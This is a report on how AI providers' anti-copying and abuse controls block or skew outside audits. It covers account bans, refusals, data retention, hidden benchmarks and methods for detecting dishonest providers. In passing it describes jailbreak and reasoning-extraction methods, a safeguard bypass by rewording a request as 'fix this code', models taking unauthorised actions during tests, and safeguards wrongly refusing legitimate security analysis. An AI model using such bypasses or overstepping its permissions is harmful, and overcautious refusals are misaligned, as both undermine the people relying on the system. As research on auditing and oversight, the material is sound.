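Anthropic has built classifiers for extraction attempts and tools for detecting coordination among accounts, which the laboratory detectors also do in a simpler form. It tries to trace a group of proxy accounts to one organisation before acting, because banning them one at a time achieves little. When it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool.

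Anthropic also shares technical indicators with other AI laboratories, cloud companies and the authorities. This helps against the divided queries that Holmgren and Jawale studied. But if one provider wrongly labels an auditor's address or payment card as part of a campaign, others may block the auditor too.

Anthropic also makes Claude's answers less useful to copiers. It shows only summaries of Claude's reasoning, and since Fable 5.1 it has prevented new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that precede the reasoning in a multi-turn conversation. Copiers used such changes to expose the reasoning. An auditor might make the same changes to test, for example, whether Claude reasons differently when an earlier message gives the user another nationality.

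Some of these defences have worked. According to Anthropic, Zhipu gave up trying to copy Fable's cybersecurity skills because the safeguards spoiled the results. It then turned to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model, whose safeguards Zhipu's employees considered weaker.

Another laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to extract its reasoning, then used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign. An auditor measuring how well Claude protects its reasoning would begin by sending much the same requests.

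The US agencies recommend that providers watch for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance, and for throughput as high as a large company's. An auditor who opens an account for one test and runs it at full speed fits the first description. The agencies also advise subtly altering the answers given to suspected copiers, but they say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for detecting such countermeasures. The altered answers might therefore mislead an auditor wrongly suspected of copying, but not the copiers.

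The US government has been slower to impose penalties. In April, the White House committed to sharing information, helping to develop best practices and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable. Uren reports that in June the administration dropped a plan to put more than 100 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, on a trade blacklist called the Entity List, to avoid raising tensions with Beijing. *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (The News International, 2026) reports that in July the administration accused Moonshot of illegally using Anthropic's technology, and that China rejected the accusation. By mid-October the administration had still not blacklisted any company over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026). A month later, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation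 in the AI Race*, Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, a bill against distillation.

It is unclear how the distillation crackdown has affected the copiers. In mid-November, Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) described distillation in China as broadening. Nine days later, unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) said the crackdown and the chip restrictions together threatened Chinese model development. Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. That estimate is only about losing computing power, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the measures against distillation.

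### Research and education accounts

In its February announcement, Anthropic said it had tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, which it called the pathways people most commonly exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. This also affects auditors, because a university group testing a hiring model, a security researcher looking for jailbreaks or a young company that sells audits would naturally use the same pathways.

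The abuse gives Anthropic a good reason to check these applicants. An account with free credits or higher limits is more useful to a proxy service than an ordinary one, and a false claim to be a student is easy to make. But Anthropic did not say how many of the 24,000 accounts came through these pathways. Even if the pathways were the most commonly exploited, as Anthropic says, most of their users could still be genuine.

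Stricter checks will also harm doctoral students more than proxy services. A proxy service that loses its student accounts can turn to stolen API keys, cloud platforms or shared subscriptions. According to Uren, the trade already supplies fake identity documents and recruits people in low-income countries to complete checks in person. A doctoral student has one identity and perhaps one suitable programme, so a refusal or a long delay may end the project.

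Uren lists university professors and students in China among the proxy services' paying customers, alongside developers, resellers and hobbyists. Some of these academics may be doing ordinary research. Anthropic is still right to count their accounts as fraudulent, but a fraudulent account does not prove that its user is copying the model.

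## Cases of outside researchers blocked or slowed

Most evidence that providers have wrongly blocked researchers comes from researchers who complained publicly and journalists who reported on their complaints. Some of these researchers were testing a model for faults, while others were using one to examine something else, such as the software in a television.

### Bans at Midjourney

In late 2023, Reid Southen, a concept artist who has worked on several major films, found that a new version of the image generator Midjourney could produce near-copies of film stills. He posted examples on X, and Midjourney revoked his access and wiped his history the same day, as the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus reported in *An artist fights back*.

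Southen opened a second account, reported more results and lost that account too. He then joined Marcus in a longer investigation. *Generative AI Has a Visual Plagiarism Problem* reports that within two weeks they found hundreds of recognisable characters from films and games, often with prompts that named neither the film nor the character. The one-word prompt "screencap" produced what looked like film frames. Southen needed two more accounts to finish the work, and Midjourney banned both. It gave no refund for the first account or the last two.

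Just before Christmas, Midjourney apparently also changed its terms, threatening a permanent ban or legal action against anyone who used the service to try to violate intellectual property rights. Marcus and Southen think the company wanted to suppress their findings. The timing fits, but Midjourney might have made the same change only to stop people copying films, since the tests involved making such copies. When Disney and Universal later sued Midjourney, their filing was full of comparisons like Marcus and Southen's, according to the website Aftermath.

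In early 2024, Midjourney banned Tim Boucher, an independent AI researcher in Canada. Boucher had noticed that innocent prompts such as "dystopian resort" could produce nude images despite the company's filters. The Debrief's *Whistleblower Who Exposed Midjourney's Nude Image Generation Banned From Platform* reports that its journalists got the same result with "beach party". Less than 24 hours later, Midjourney notified Boucher of the ban without giving a reason. He asked for a refund, his images and the company's records on him, but had received no answer when the article appeared. Another news outlet ran similar prompts that week and still got nude images, so the fault remained after Boucher was banned.

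In an earlier, less clear case, Midjourney banned a user for making realistic pictures of politicians cheating on their wives. The user, whom the Daily Dot quotes, meant the series as a warning about blackmail, but the pictures broke the company's rules whatever their purpose.

Southen and Boucher both lost their accounts within about a day, and Southen had already published his examples. Midjourney may have reacted to the publicity rather than the traffic, in which case a detector with fewer false positives would not have helped.

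*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection have also suspended accounts during research in the public interest, though Midjourney did so most often. The paper omits most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so readers cannot tell what the researchers asked, which control stopped them or whether they got their accounts back. The only case it describes is Southen's, and he co-wrote the paper, so it does not independently confirm his story. It adds that the lost fees soon came to hundreds of dollars and that Midjourney blocked credit cards and e-mail addresses, which made new accounts harder to open.

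### Warnings about o1's reasoning

OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. Users could see only a filtered version of the model's reasoning. When some tried to obtain the original text, OpenAI began sending them warnings.

PC Gamer's *Please halt this activity* quotes one of the e-mails, which threatened users with loss of access to the model if they continued. One X user, thebes, received the warning just for using the words "reasoning trace" in a prompt. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, got a warning in the chat window after telling the model *not* to reveal anything about its reasoning trace. His case suggests that OpenAI was matching phrases regardless of meaning. Landymore's *OpenAI Threatening to Ban Users for Asking Strawberry About Its Reasoning* reports that accounts of the trigger differed, and that some users said the word "reasoning"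 was enough.

OpenAI correctly detected a jailbreak attempt in at least one case. 80 Level's *OpenAI threatens people who try to probe new ChatGPT models* lists Marco Figueroa of Mozilla among the recipients of warnings. He had been attempting a jailbreak, though his purpose was to find faults.

OpenAI gave several reasons for hiding the reasoning, including competitive advantage. According to Business Insider's *Don't ask OpenAI's new model how it 'thinks'* (2024), it also wanted to leave the text unaltered so that it could monitor the model, for example for signs of manipulating a user. An outside auditor might want to read the reasoning for the same signs. The reports describe warnings, not suspensions, but a researcher who relies on the same account for other work has good reason to stop after one warning.

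### Evaluators who could not test the whole model

Professional evaluators are less likely to lose their accounts, but they can still fail to get an answer from the model they want to test. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its classifiers blocked many questions on biology and cybersecurity. Artificial Analysis saw the model switch to Claude Opus 4.8 on about 8 percent of tasks, and other testers had more trouble.

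*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a company that tests models on economically useful tasks, got refusals on nearly all its biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI published two sets of scores. On GPQA Diamond, a graduate-level science test, Fable 5 came second with 93.18 percent when Opus 4.8 answered the questions that Fable 5's safeguards had blocked. When Vals AI counted refusals as failures, Fable 5 came 94th with 55.56 percent. The difference implies that Opus 4.8 correctly answered about 38 percent of the questions. Neither score shows how well Fable 5 would have answered the blocked questions.

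Counting refusals as failures lowered the score on Vals AI's overall index only from 75.14 to 74.92 percent, so the effect was easy to miss in a broad average.

Fable 5's safeguards blocked about 35 percent of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks for AI agents. In Claude Code, Opus 4.8 took over blocked tasks partway through, and the switch appeared only in a separate log, so the evaluators had to separate the results by whether Opus 4.8 had taken part. Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6 percent when Opus 4.8 took part. The two groups contain different tasks, so the gap does not isolate the effect of switching models.

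The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of reasoning tests, did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because Anthropic required every user of the model to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days. ARC Prize requires the providers it tests to agree to keep no data, because its test questions lose their value if they leak. It offered to publish results if Anthropic let it test without handing over the questions. Anthropic could test Fable 5 for misuse more easily with those records, but its requirement left the model without an independent score from ARC Prize.

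Outside testers can also run out of time. In July, the foundation tested Claude Opus 5 at two levels of reasoning effort on its two older tests, but at only one level on the newest, ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes the omission to "the short testing window". The model set a record of 30.2 percent at the level tested, and might have scored higher still at the highest level, which was not tested.

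These evaluators reported classifiers, a data-retention rule and a lack of time as obstacles. Higher rate limits would not have removed the first two.

### Access that depends on more than the provider's API

On 12 June 2026, three days after Fable 5's public release, every customer lost access to it. The US government had ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards offered to selected organisations. Anthropic could not separate customers by citizenship, so it suspended access for everyone. The software developer Simon Willison, whose script sent Fable 5 a greeting every minute, recorded the first failure less than five hours after Anthropic received the order.

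Evaluators who tested Fable 5 through the API lost access along with all other customers. Anthropic restored the model on 1 July, according to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #76*. Neither Willison nor Poireault's *Cyber Experts Urge US to Lift Ban on Anthropic's Frontier AI Models* (2026) names an evaluation that the order interrupted.

The order apparently followed a test of the model's safeguards. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and read the government's report, said that researchers had given Fable 5 code with known flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but complied when they asked it to "fix this code". The researchers then used further manual steps to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this normal defensive work, and 54 security professionals signed a letter asking the government to lift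 the restrictions. Whether or not the government was right, anyone who finds another way around a safeguard now knows that reporting it could lead to everyone losing access to the model, including themselves.

Government testers often have access that ordinary customers lack, but it depends on the developer's cooperation. The UK's AI Security Institute can test models with developers' cybersecurity filters switched off to measure what the models can do without them. In September, ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic had not let the institute test Mythos 5.1 before release, although similar American organisations had tested it. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, began testing the older Mythos 5 only after months of talks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests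 for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

Anthropic also temporarily paused outside cybersecurity evaluations of its unreleased models after three incidents, which it disclosed in July, in which models without their normal safeguards took unauthorised actions during tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that in one case, an outside evaluator's misconfigured test environment gave the model access to the internet. The incidents were a good reason to delay research, and Anthropic briefly paused its own tests of unreleased models as well, so it is unlikely that it was simply trying to avoid scrutiny.

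### When the tester is a competitor

In 2025, shortly before OpenAI released GPT-5, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to the Claude API. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing products, and a spokesperson said OpenAI's technical staff had been using Anthropic's coding tools before the launch. The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*, which draws on reporting by WIRED, says OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and systematically compared Claude with its own models on programming, creative writing, and safety subjects such as self-harm and defamation.

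OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was "industry standard" and helped improve safety. It called Anthropic's decision disappointing and pointed out that Anthropic still had access to OpenAI's API.

Anthropic said it would continue to allow access for benchmarking and safety evaluations. TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* took this to include OpenAI, but according to The Decoder, Anthropic did not clarify whether OpenAI would still qualify. The exception is also difficult to apply. In the earlier example, a competitor and a separate auditor sent a model the same 50,000 questions, but here OpenAI may have been both. A company that compares how two models respond to questions about self-harm is conducting a safety evaluation, but it can also use the results to improve its own product.

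This block differed from the bans at Midjourney because Anthropic knew who its customer was and objected to how the customer used the answers. An identity check or a better classifier would not have settled the dispute. Anthropic had also been open about commercial considerations in June, when it withdrew most of the Claude access of Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI reportedly planned to buy. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, cited limited computing capacity but added that it would be "odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI".

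### The television case

In the autumn of 2026, many people began using AI agents to reverse-engineer their own devices, working out how the software operates from the finished program. A free tool called Reverse Engineer Anything made this much easier. Owners used it to revive gadgets that manufacturers had abandoned and to remove advertising from smart televisions. They were not testing the AI models, but their requests resembled those of someone looking for a way to attack a device.

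A security researcher who posts on X as log4j analysed a 2025 Samsung television with the help of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and published the analysis on about 21 October. On 23 October, OpenAI deactivated the researcher's account for "cyber abuse". The researcher also lost about $500, according to *禁令解封！拆自家电视被封号，11天后OpenAI低头道歉，Anthropic不听* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The researcher protested that the work had involved only their own devices, on their own premises, and that they had never used OpenAI's models to hunt for vulnerabilities or write attack code.

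Others were complaining too, including Eric S. Raymond, a well-known open-source advocate. On 26 October, Tarun Gogineni, an OpenAI engineer, replied publicly that the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries" (Koebler, 2026, *Reverse Engineer Anything*). He added that OpenAI did not prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem.

On 3 November, 11 days after the suspension, log4j posted a screenshot of an e-mail in which OpenAI apologised for having "incorrectly deactivated" the account and restored access. The e-mail did not mention reverse engineering, and OpenAI did not announce any change of policy. Most details of the case come from the researcher's own posts, but Gogineni's statement supports the main point, that a classifier had misclassified the researcher's activity.

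Similar mistakes affected other users. VPNLab.io's *Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* (2026) mentions a user who reported on 12 October that OpenAI had banned their four-year-old account after they tried to use the same tool with Codex. On 2 November, another developer reported a "cyber abuse" warning after a security review of their own code.

A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, describes an even more ordinary task. The poster used Codex to write a tool that exported account records from their own service, and received a warning about a day later. OpenAI rejected the appeal without saying which request had caused the warning or what to avoid. A researcher who doesn't know what triggered a warning can likewise only guess how to avoid the next one.

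Anthropic's users reported refusals but no bans. When Claude Code reroutes a flagged cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8, the session stays on that model until the user switches back (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus*). This is much milder than suspension because the user keeps the account and can carry on with other work.

However, even a refusal can cause harm in an emergency. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, the site's staff tried to use Claude to analyse the attack. According to the 凤凰网 article, Claude refused many of the requests because its safeguards treated the analysis of attack code and logs as an attack. The staff instead used GLM-5.2, an open model they could run on their own machines, to reconstruct about 17,000 of the attackers' actions. Running the model themselves also kept the attack data and stolen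 passwords inside the company.

Matt Brown, a security researcher who analyses devices professionally, is also moving to models he can run himself, and has complained that the large laboratories' rules could change without warning. Running a large model takes money and skill, and it doesn't help an auditor who wants to test Claude or Codex. A researcher who loses an account over work on a television can no longer use that account to test the provider's models.

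### How often it happens

A few well-documented cases cannot establish a rate, which would require knowing how many researchers used these models and how many of them lost access by mistake. OpenAI has not said how many accounts the Codex blocks affected, and Longpre and colleagues do not give a total for their unnamed cases.

The public cases are also unlikely to be typical. Southen, Boucher and log4j spoke openly, whereas a researcher who still has an account and fears losing it has reason to stay quiet. Publicity may also have affected the outcome. OpenAI reversed its decision on log4j after a widely shared complaint, but upheld the warning to the developer on its forum. The two cases differ in other ways, so this is only a suspicion.

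Some reports probably make the problem look larger than it is. Outsiders usually hear only the user's side, and some users who call themselves researchers may have broken the rules. Koebler mentions the closure of Decomp.wtf, a project for reverse-engineering games, alongside the blocks on Codex and Claude. But VPNLab.io found that the project's author closed it after objections from other game reverse-engineers, not because of pressure from an AI company.

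### Research that nobody began

Longpre and colleagues describe how the fear of suspension affects research. A researcher who loses an account over a safety test also loses it for every other project. Many researchers wait until someone else has tried a method without being punished, then follow that example closely. Some choose milder attacks, or study text when images would be more revealing. Others share their findings only with people they know, which makes the work harder to check.

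The fear may also influence which models researchers test. Longpre and colleagues found that most of this work focused on OpenAI's models and Meta's Llama models. Researchers could download Llama and test it without risking the loss of an account. OpenAI's models were popular because they were capable and widely used, and because the company often enforced its rules loosely. Models from stricter providers may therefore have received less testing, although they were not necessarily safer.

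Longpre et al. drew this evidence from informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do safety research. They acknowledge that this sample leaves out people who were too worried to start. It can show how researchers changed their projects, but not how many they abandoned.

A rate limit can reduce research without anyone complaining. An auditor who wants to make 300,000 queries but has time for only 10,000 will probably publish the smaller study. If it finds no faults, the 3/n rule rules out only faults more common than 3 in 10,000, whereas the larger study could have ruled out those more common than 1 in 100,000. Readers will not know that a rate limit caused the small sample unless the auditor says so.

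## What query logs reveal about an audit

An auditor who never loses an account still gives the provider a copy of the test. The provider's logs may hold every question, and the name on the account may show who is asking. The provider could train its next model on the questions, or give the auditor better answers than other customers get.

### Test questions as training data

In *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024) reviewed 212 papers that had tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 between November 2022 and October 2023. In 90 of them, the researchers had used the ChatGPT website, where the terms allowed OpenAI to train on whatever users typed, and so had exposed about 4.7 million test items from 263 benchmarks. Users could opt out, but Balloccu and colleagues found no sign that any of these researchers did.

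OpenAI opened an API for ChatGPT's models in March 2023 and did not train on what customers sent through it. Most researchers then switched to it, but some kept using the website for months, often because it was free.

A test question sent this way may be more useful for training than one copied from the internet, because the researcher has attached an instruction explaining the task. Some researchers also pasted in the correct answers. But the review shows only that OpenAI could have trained on this material, not that it did. The total may also be too high, since the reviewers assumed that a paper had used a whole dataset unless it mentioned sampling.

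### What providers keep now

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic trains on API data without the customer's permission, according to their current terms, but both keep some of it. The table draws on OpenAI's developer documentation and two Anthropic pages, *Covered Models* and *How long do you store my organization's data?* "Covered models" are Anthropic's most capable ones, currently the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards.

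| Data | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API, prompts and answers in abuse logs | usually up to 30 days |
| Anthropic API, covered models | at least 30 days |
| Anthropic API, other models | up to 30 days |
| Anthropic, prompts and answers flagged as breaking its rules | up to 2 years |
| Anthropic, classifier scores for flagged conversations | up to 7 years |

Anthropic promises more for its other models. Its developer documentation, *API and data retention*, says that the company does not keep prompts and answers by default.

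Both companies also offer zero-data-retention agreements, under which they delete prompts and answers after replying. Customers need the company's approval, and the agreements have gaps that matter to auditors. Even under such an agreement, Anthropic may keep flagged material for up to two years. The questions a safety auditor most wants to keep secret, such as those testing whether a model would help make a weapon, are also the most likely to be flagged. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a customer to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", which an audit of severe risks could easily resemble. Neither company's agreement covers batches, so an auditor who sends 50,000 questions as a batch to get the half-price rate gives up zero retention for them.

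Anthropic has partly relaxed the 30-day data retention rule that kept ARC Prize from testing Fable 5 at its launch. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that the company was responding to customers' complaints. The rule still applies by default, but Anthropic temporarily lets eligible customers use Fable models with zero retention for their "own internal business applications". It is unclear whether a published benchmark would qualify. Anthropic plans to replace this exception with a system that stores the monitoring data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls.

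*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar system that OpenAI is introducing. Software looks for signs of misuse across related requests, but the prompts stay on the customer's infrastructure, and OpenAI receives only the type and severity of any alert. This could suit the owner of a secret benchmark, who would otherwise have to trust the provider's staff not to look at the prompts.

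### Why providers want the logs

Some attacks are visible only across many requests. In *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same prompt hundreds of times until a version gets past the safeguards. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, described a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, either of which might look harmless alone.

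Logs also help a provider trace an attack after discovering it. Once it has identified one fraudulent account, it can search older traffic for other accounts that sent similar prompts. The 30-day limit restricts this search, because a provider that discovers a campaign after six weeks will have lost the earliest prompts unless a classifier flagged them.

In a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026), Anthropic predicted that requiring data retention would be unpopular and could harm its business, especially if competitors did not do the same. The security argument was therefore unlikely to be only a pretext, though OpenAI's system may show that a provider can detect such patterns without holding the data itself.

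Anthropic also limits who can read the logs. By default, none of its staff can, and when someone reviews a flagged conversation, a tamper-proof record shows who looked. Anthropic offers eligible organisations a log of such access, which a benchmark's owner could use to see whether anyone had opened the questions, but not what they did with them afterwards.

### How a private benchmark protects its questions

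Besides using contracts, ARC Prize limits who can see its test tasks. In addition to its public tasks, it has a "semi-private" set that it sends to commercial providers under zero-retention agreements, and a private set that only a few trusted parties can use. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that each of these sets contains 120 tasks in ARC-AGI-2, the foundation's second test. The foundation accepts that the semi-private tasks may still leak slowly, so it releases a new version of the test roughly once a year.

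It also compares each model's scores on the public and semi-private tasks. If the gap narrows over time, developers may have gained access to the hidden tasks or tuned their models to them. This check becomes less useful as models approach full marks, because the gap must then narrow whether or not anything leaked. ARC Prize's *Results* already lists GPT-6.2 at 98.5 percent on the first test and 95.8 percent on the second. The page now has scores for Fable 5 on both tests but does not give the retention terms.

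A provider can prepare for a test without seeing its hidden questions, because a benchmark's format must eventually become public even if the questions stay secret. Claude Opus 5 made a large jump on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games. The Decoder reported that it improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on Witness, a private benchmark of similar games run by Guanghan Ning. In a puzzle built from common elements, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on similar games, though the Witness results cannot show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that the results do not rule out a broader improvement in reasoning.

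### Answering the auditor differently

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the tests and turned the pollution controls fully on. The software weakened the controls on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the difference by driving the cars on roads with portable measuring equipment, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

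An AI provider would find this easier, since it can recognise the test from a declared account before the test begins. None of the studies discussed here documents a provider giving a recognised auditor better answers than its other customers. That is only weak evidence of honesty, because successful cheating would leave no trace in the audit itself.

The closest documented case involves Meta's Ad Library, a public tool for searching the company's adverts. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 Reuters report, which found that Meta had tracked the keywords and celebrity names that Japanese regulators used to look for scams. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the adverts they turned up. The regulators therefore saw fewer scams, although Meta had not begun screening all its adverts.

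AI companies already have the technical means to answer an auditor's queries with a different model or to alter the answers. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly answered some of their customers' requests with Claude, and US security agencies recommend altering the answers given to users suspected of copying a model.

### The mathematics of a dishonest provider

A provider may need to change very few answers to pass. Godinot and colleagues consider an audit that compares how often a model approves people from two groups, with 200 people in each. Changing one answer moves a group's approval rate by 1/200, or half a percentage point, so the provider can shrink the gap by a full point by changing two answers out of 400. In general it must change at least

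(d − ε) × n_min

answers, where d is the true gap, ε is the gap that the auditor tolerates, and n_min is the size of the smaller group. In the earlier example of a hiring model that rejects 10 percent of one group and 12 percent of another, the auditor needed about 3,800 CVs per group. The provider could erase the whole gap by changing 76 answers, or 1 percent of the total.

The auditor can include check questions whose honest answers are already known, perhaps from asking them through an ordinary account. If the provider changes m of n answers, k check questions catch it with probability

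1 − (1 − qm/n)^k,

where q is the chance that the provider fails to recognise a check question as one. Even if it recognises none of them, 20 check questions have only a 10 percent chance of exposing two changes among 400 answers. A hundred check questions would raise this to 39 percent.

Godinot and colleagues propose hiding the real questions among many decoys. The provider answers the whole set and commits to its answers. The auditor then collects only the answers it needs through private information retrieval, a cryptographic method that conceals which ones it chose. To be confident of passing, the provider has to change many more answers, which makes it easier to catch. The method needs a regulator who can compel the provider to take part.

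However, decoys do not hide the auditor. A provider that knows an audit is under way could answer every query in the set with a fairer model than the one its customers use. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) proves that an auditor who sees only one audit interface cannot detect manipulated answers that meet the fairness threshold. Such an audit certifies only the interface, so the auditor needs another source of information about the service, such as answers that ordinary users received.

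Knowledge of the subject can also help. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025), the auditor decides in advance which sets of answers would be plausible from an honest provider. For example, if the auditor knows the correct decisions in many cases, a model that suddenly makes odd mistakes in favour of one group will look suspicious. This works only if the provider does not know exactly what the auditor expects. When there are more auditors, the provider might collude with one of them, so the method in *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) checks each auditor's new reports against that auditor's own history.

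A provider could also behave honestly during the audit and change its model afterwards. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) calls an audit manipulation-proof if every model that agrees with the recorded answers has a fairness gap close to the audit's estimate. The estimate then stays accurate after the provider changes its model, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the audit's queries.

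Random sampling does not meet this standard. An auditor who asks about 10,000 randomly chosen members of a group of 20,000 gets an accurate estimate of the group's approval rate. But the provider can later change its decisions on the other 10,000, which could move the rate by up to 50 percentage points without contradicting any recorded answer.

A manipulation-proof audit can instead choose queries that reveal the model. For a linear model with 40 inputs and an error of 1 percent, this takes roughly 280 yes/no queries, compared with about 10,000 for random sampling, ignoring constant factors. Someone copying the model would send the same queries, so the most reliable audit of a simple model is also an extraction attack. Yan and Zhang looked for ways to audit a model without fully copying it. One method they found needs the fewest queries possible in the worst case for a method without random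 choices, but choosing those queries takes an impractical amount of computation. A second, randomised method is more practical and needs only somewhat more queries.

Both methods require the auditor to know what kind of model the provider uses, and that this kind cannot give every possible combination of answers. A model without this limit can change its behaviour on every question the auditor did not ask, as in the random-sampling example. Large language models probably come close to this. *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (2024) treats the number of queries as fixed, because auditors usually agree it with the platform beforehand, and measures how much the fairness gap could still change.

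### Detecting a swapped model

A provider could also save money by secretly running a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect this. A quantised model, a copy that stores its weights with less precision, was the hardest substitute to spot. Programs trained to tell the original's text from the copy's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmarks hardly helped either. For example, one large Llama model scored 88.4 percent on a set of arithmetic problems, and its quantised copy scored 87.5.

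They also applied MMD, the statistic Liu, Guo and Dong used to find copiers' queries, to the model's answers. On large models, it could detect when a quantised copy gave all the answers, but it did no better than chance when the copy gave only 20 percent of them.

Log probabilities were more sensitive, but the provider has to supply them and the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model for comparison. The strongest option was a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can certify which program and weights it is running. It reduced tokens produced per second by under 3 percent in a test with 64 simultaneous requests, but providers have to choose to install it.

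*API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a more sensitive test that needs only text. It measures how surprising each answer would be if the advertised model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which make all the answers somewhat more or less surprising, so the test first adjusts for this shift and then counts the answers that still look out of place.

In 13 of 16 settings, the *API-TAIL* test had at least a 69 percent chance of detecting that a tenth of the answers came from another model, using 200 requests that cost under $0.16 in total. Its highest false alarm rate among 26 apparently honest services was 6.9 percent. Versions of MMD and another earlier test detected nothing at this level of substitution. But *API-TAIL* also failed completely in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model.

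The test needs the advertised model's weights, so it works for open models that many companies host, but not for Claude or GPT-6. It also assumes that the provider swaps models at random. Cai and colleagues describe a provider that recognises well-known test questions and sends only those to the genuine model. A provider that recognises the auditor's account could send all of the auditor's queries to the genuine model and pass every test of this kind.

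### Declared and undeclared accounts

An auditor of a closed model can compare two accounts instead. Suppose a declared account sends 5,000 questions and finds no faults, while the version that the public uses fails 2 percent of the time. By the 3/p rule, 150 similar questions from an ordinary account should be enough to reveal a fault. The exact probability is

1 − 0.98^150 ≈ 95 percent.

At the GPT-6 Astra prices used earlier, the 150 queries cost about $4.

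Finding a fault is easier than proving that the provider treats the accounts differently. If both accounts received the same service, a fault would be equally likely to turn up in any of the 5,150 queries, so the chance that it fell among the 150 from the ordinary account would be 150/5,150, or about 3 percent. The auditor should expect about three faults, and the chance that all three fell among those 150 queries would be about 1 in 40,000. But if the declared account had also sent only 150 queries, all three faults would fall in the ordinary account by chance about one time in eight.

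Even a clear difference between the two accounts' results could have an innocent cause. The provider may have updated the model between the tests, or its classifiers may have rated one account as lower risk than the other. The auditor should therefore run both tests at the same time with the same settings. The two sets of questions should be similar but not identical, because a provider that keeps logs could match them and recognise the second account.

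Protecting an auditor's account thus conflicts with getting a trustworthy result. A provider can exempt a declared auditor from bans, as one did for the UK's AI Security Institute, but it then knows which answers the auditor will judge. An ordinary account gives better evidence of what the public receives, but the provider may mistake the auditor for an attacker and suspend the account, and identity checks make it harder to open another. Small undeclared tests also reveal only common faults, because finding rare ones takes too many queries to pass off as ordinary use. Undeclared tests are therefore more useful for spot-checking a declared audit than for replacing it.

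## Researcher access programmes compared

An auditor can declare an account by joining a researcher access programme, which gives selected researchers free credits, higher limits or deeper access to a provider's models. Several studies have compared these programmes and related policies, mainly using what the companies publish.

### The 2024 policy table

Longpre and colleagues examined the policies of seven companies and marked whether each met, partly met or failed a set of criteria. The table gives most of their results as of March 2024. A safe harbour here is a promise not to take legal action against good-faith researchers. "Process" means the company explains how it enforces its rules, and "reasons" means it tells users why it blocked a request.

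| Company | Public API or open model | Researcher programme | Bug bounty | Safe harbour | Process | Reasons | Appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes | no | partly |
| Google | yes | no | yes | no | no | partly | no |
| Anthropic | no | partly | no | partly | yes | no | no |
| Inflection | no | no | no | no | no | partly | partly |
| Meta | yes | yes | yes | partly | no | no | no |
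| Midjourney | no | no | no | no | no | no | partly |
| Cohere | yes | yes | no | partly | no | no | no |

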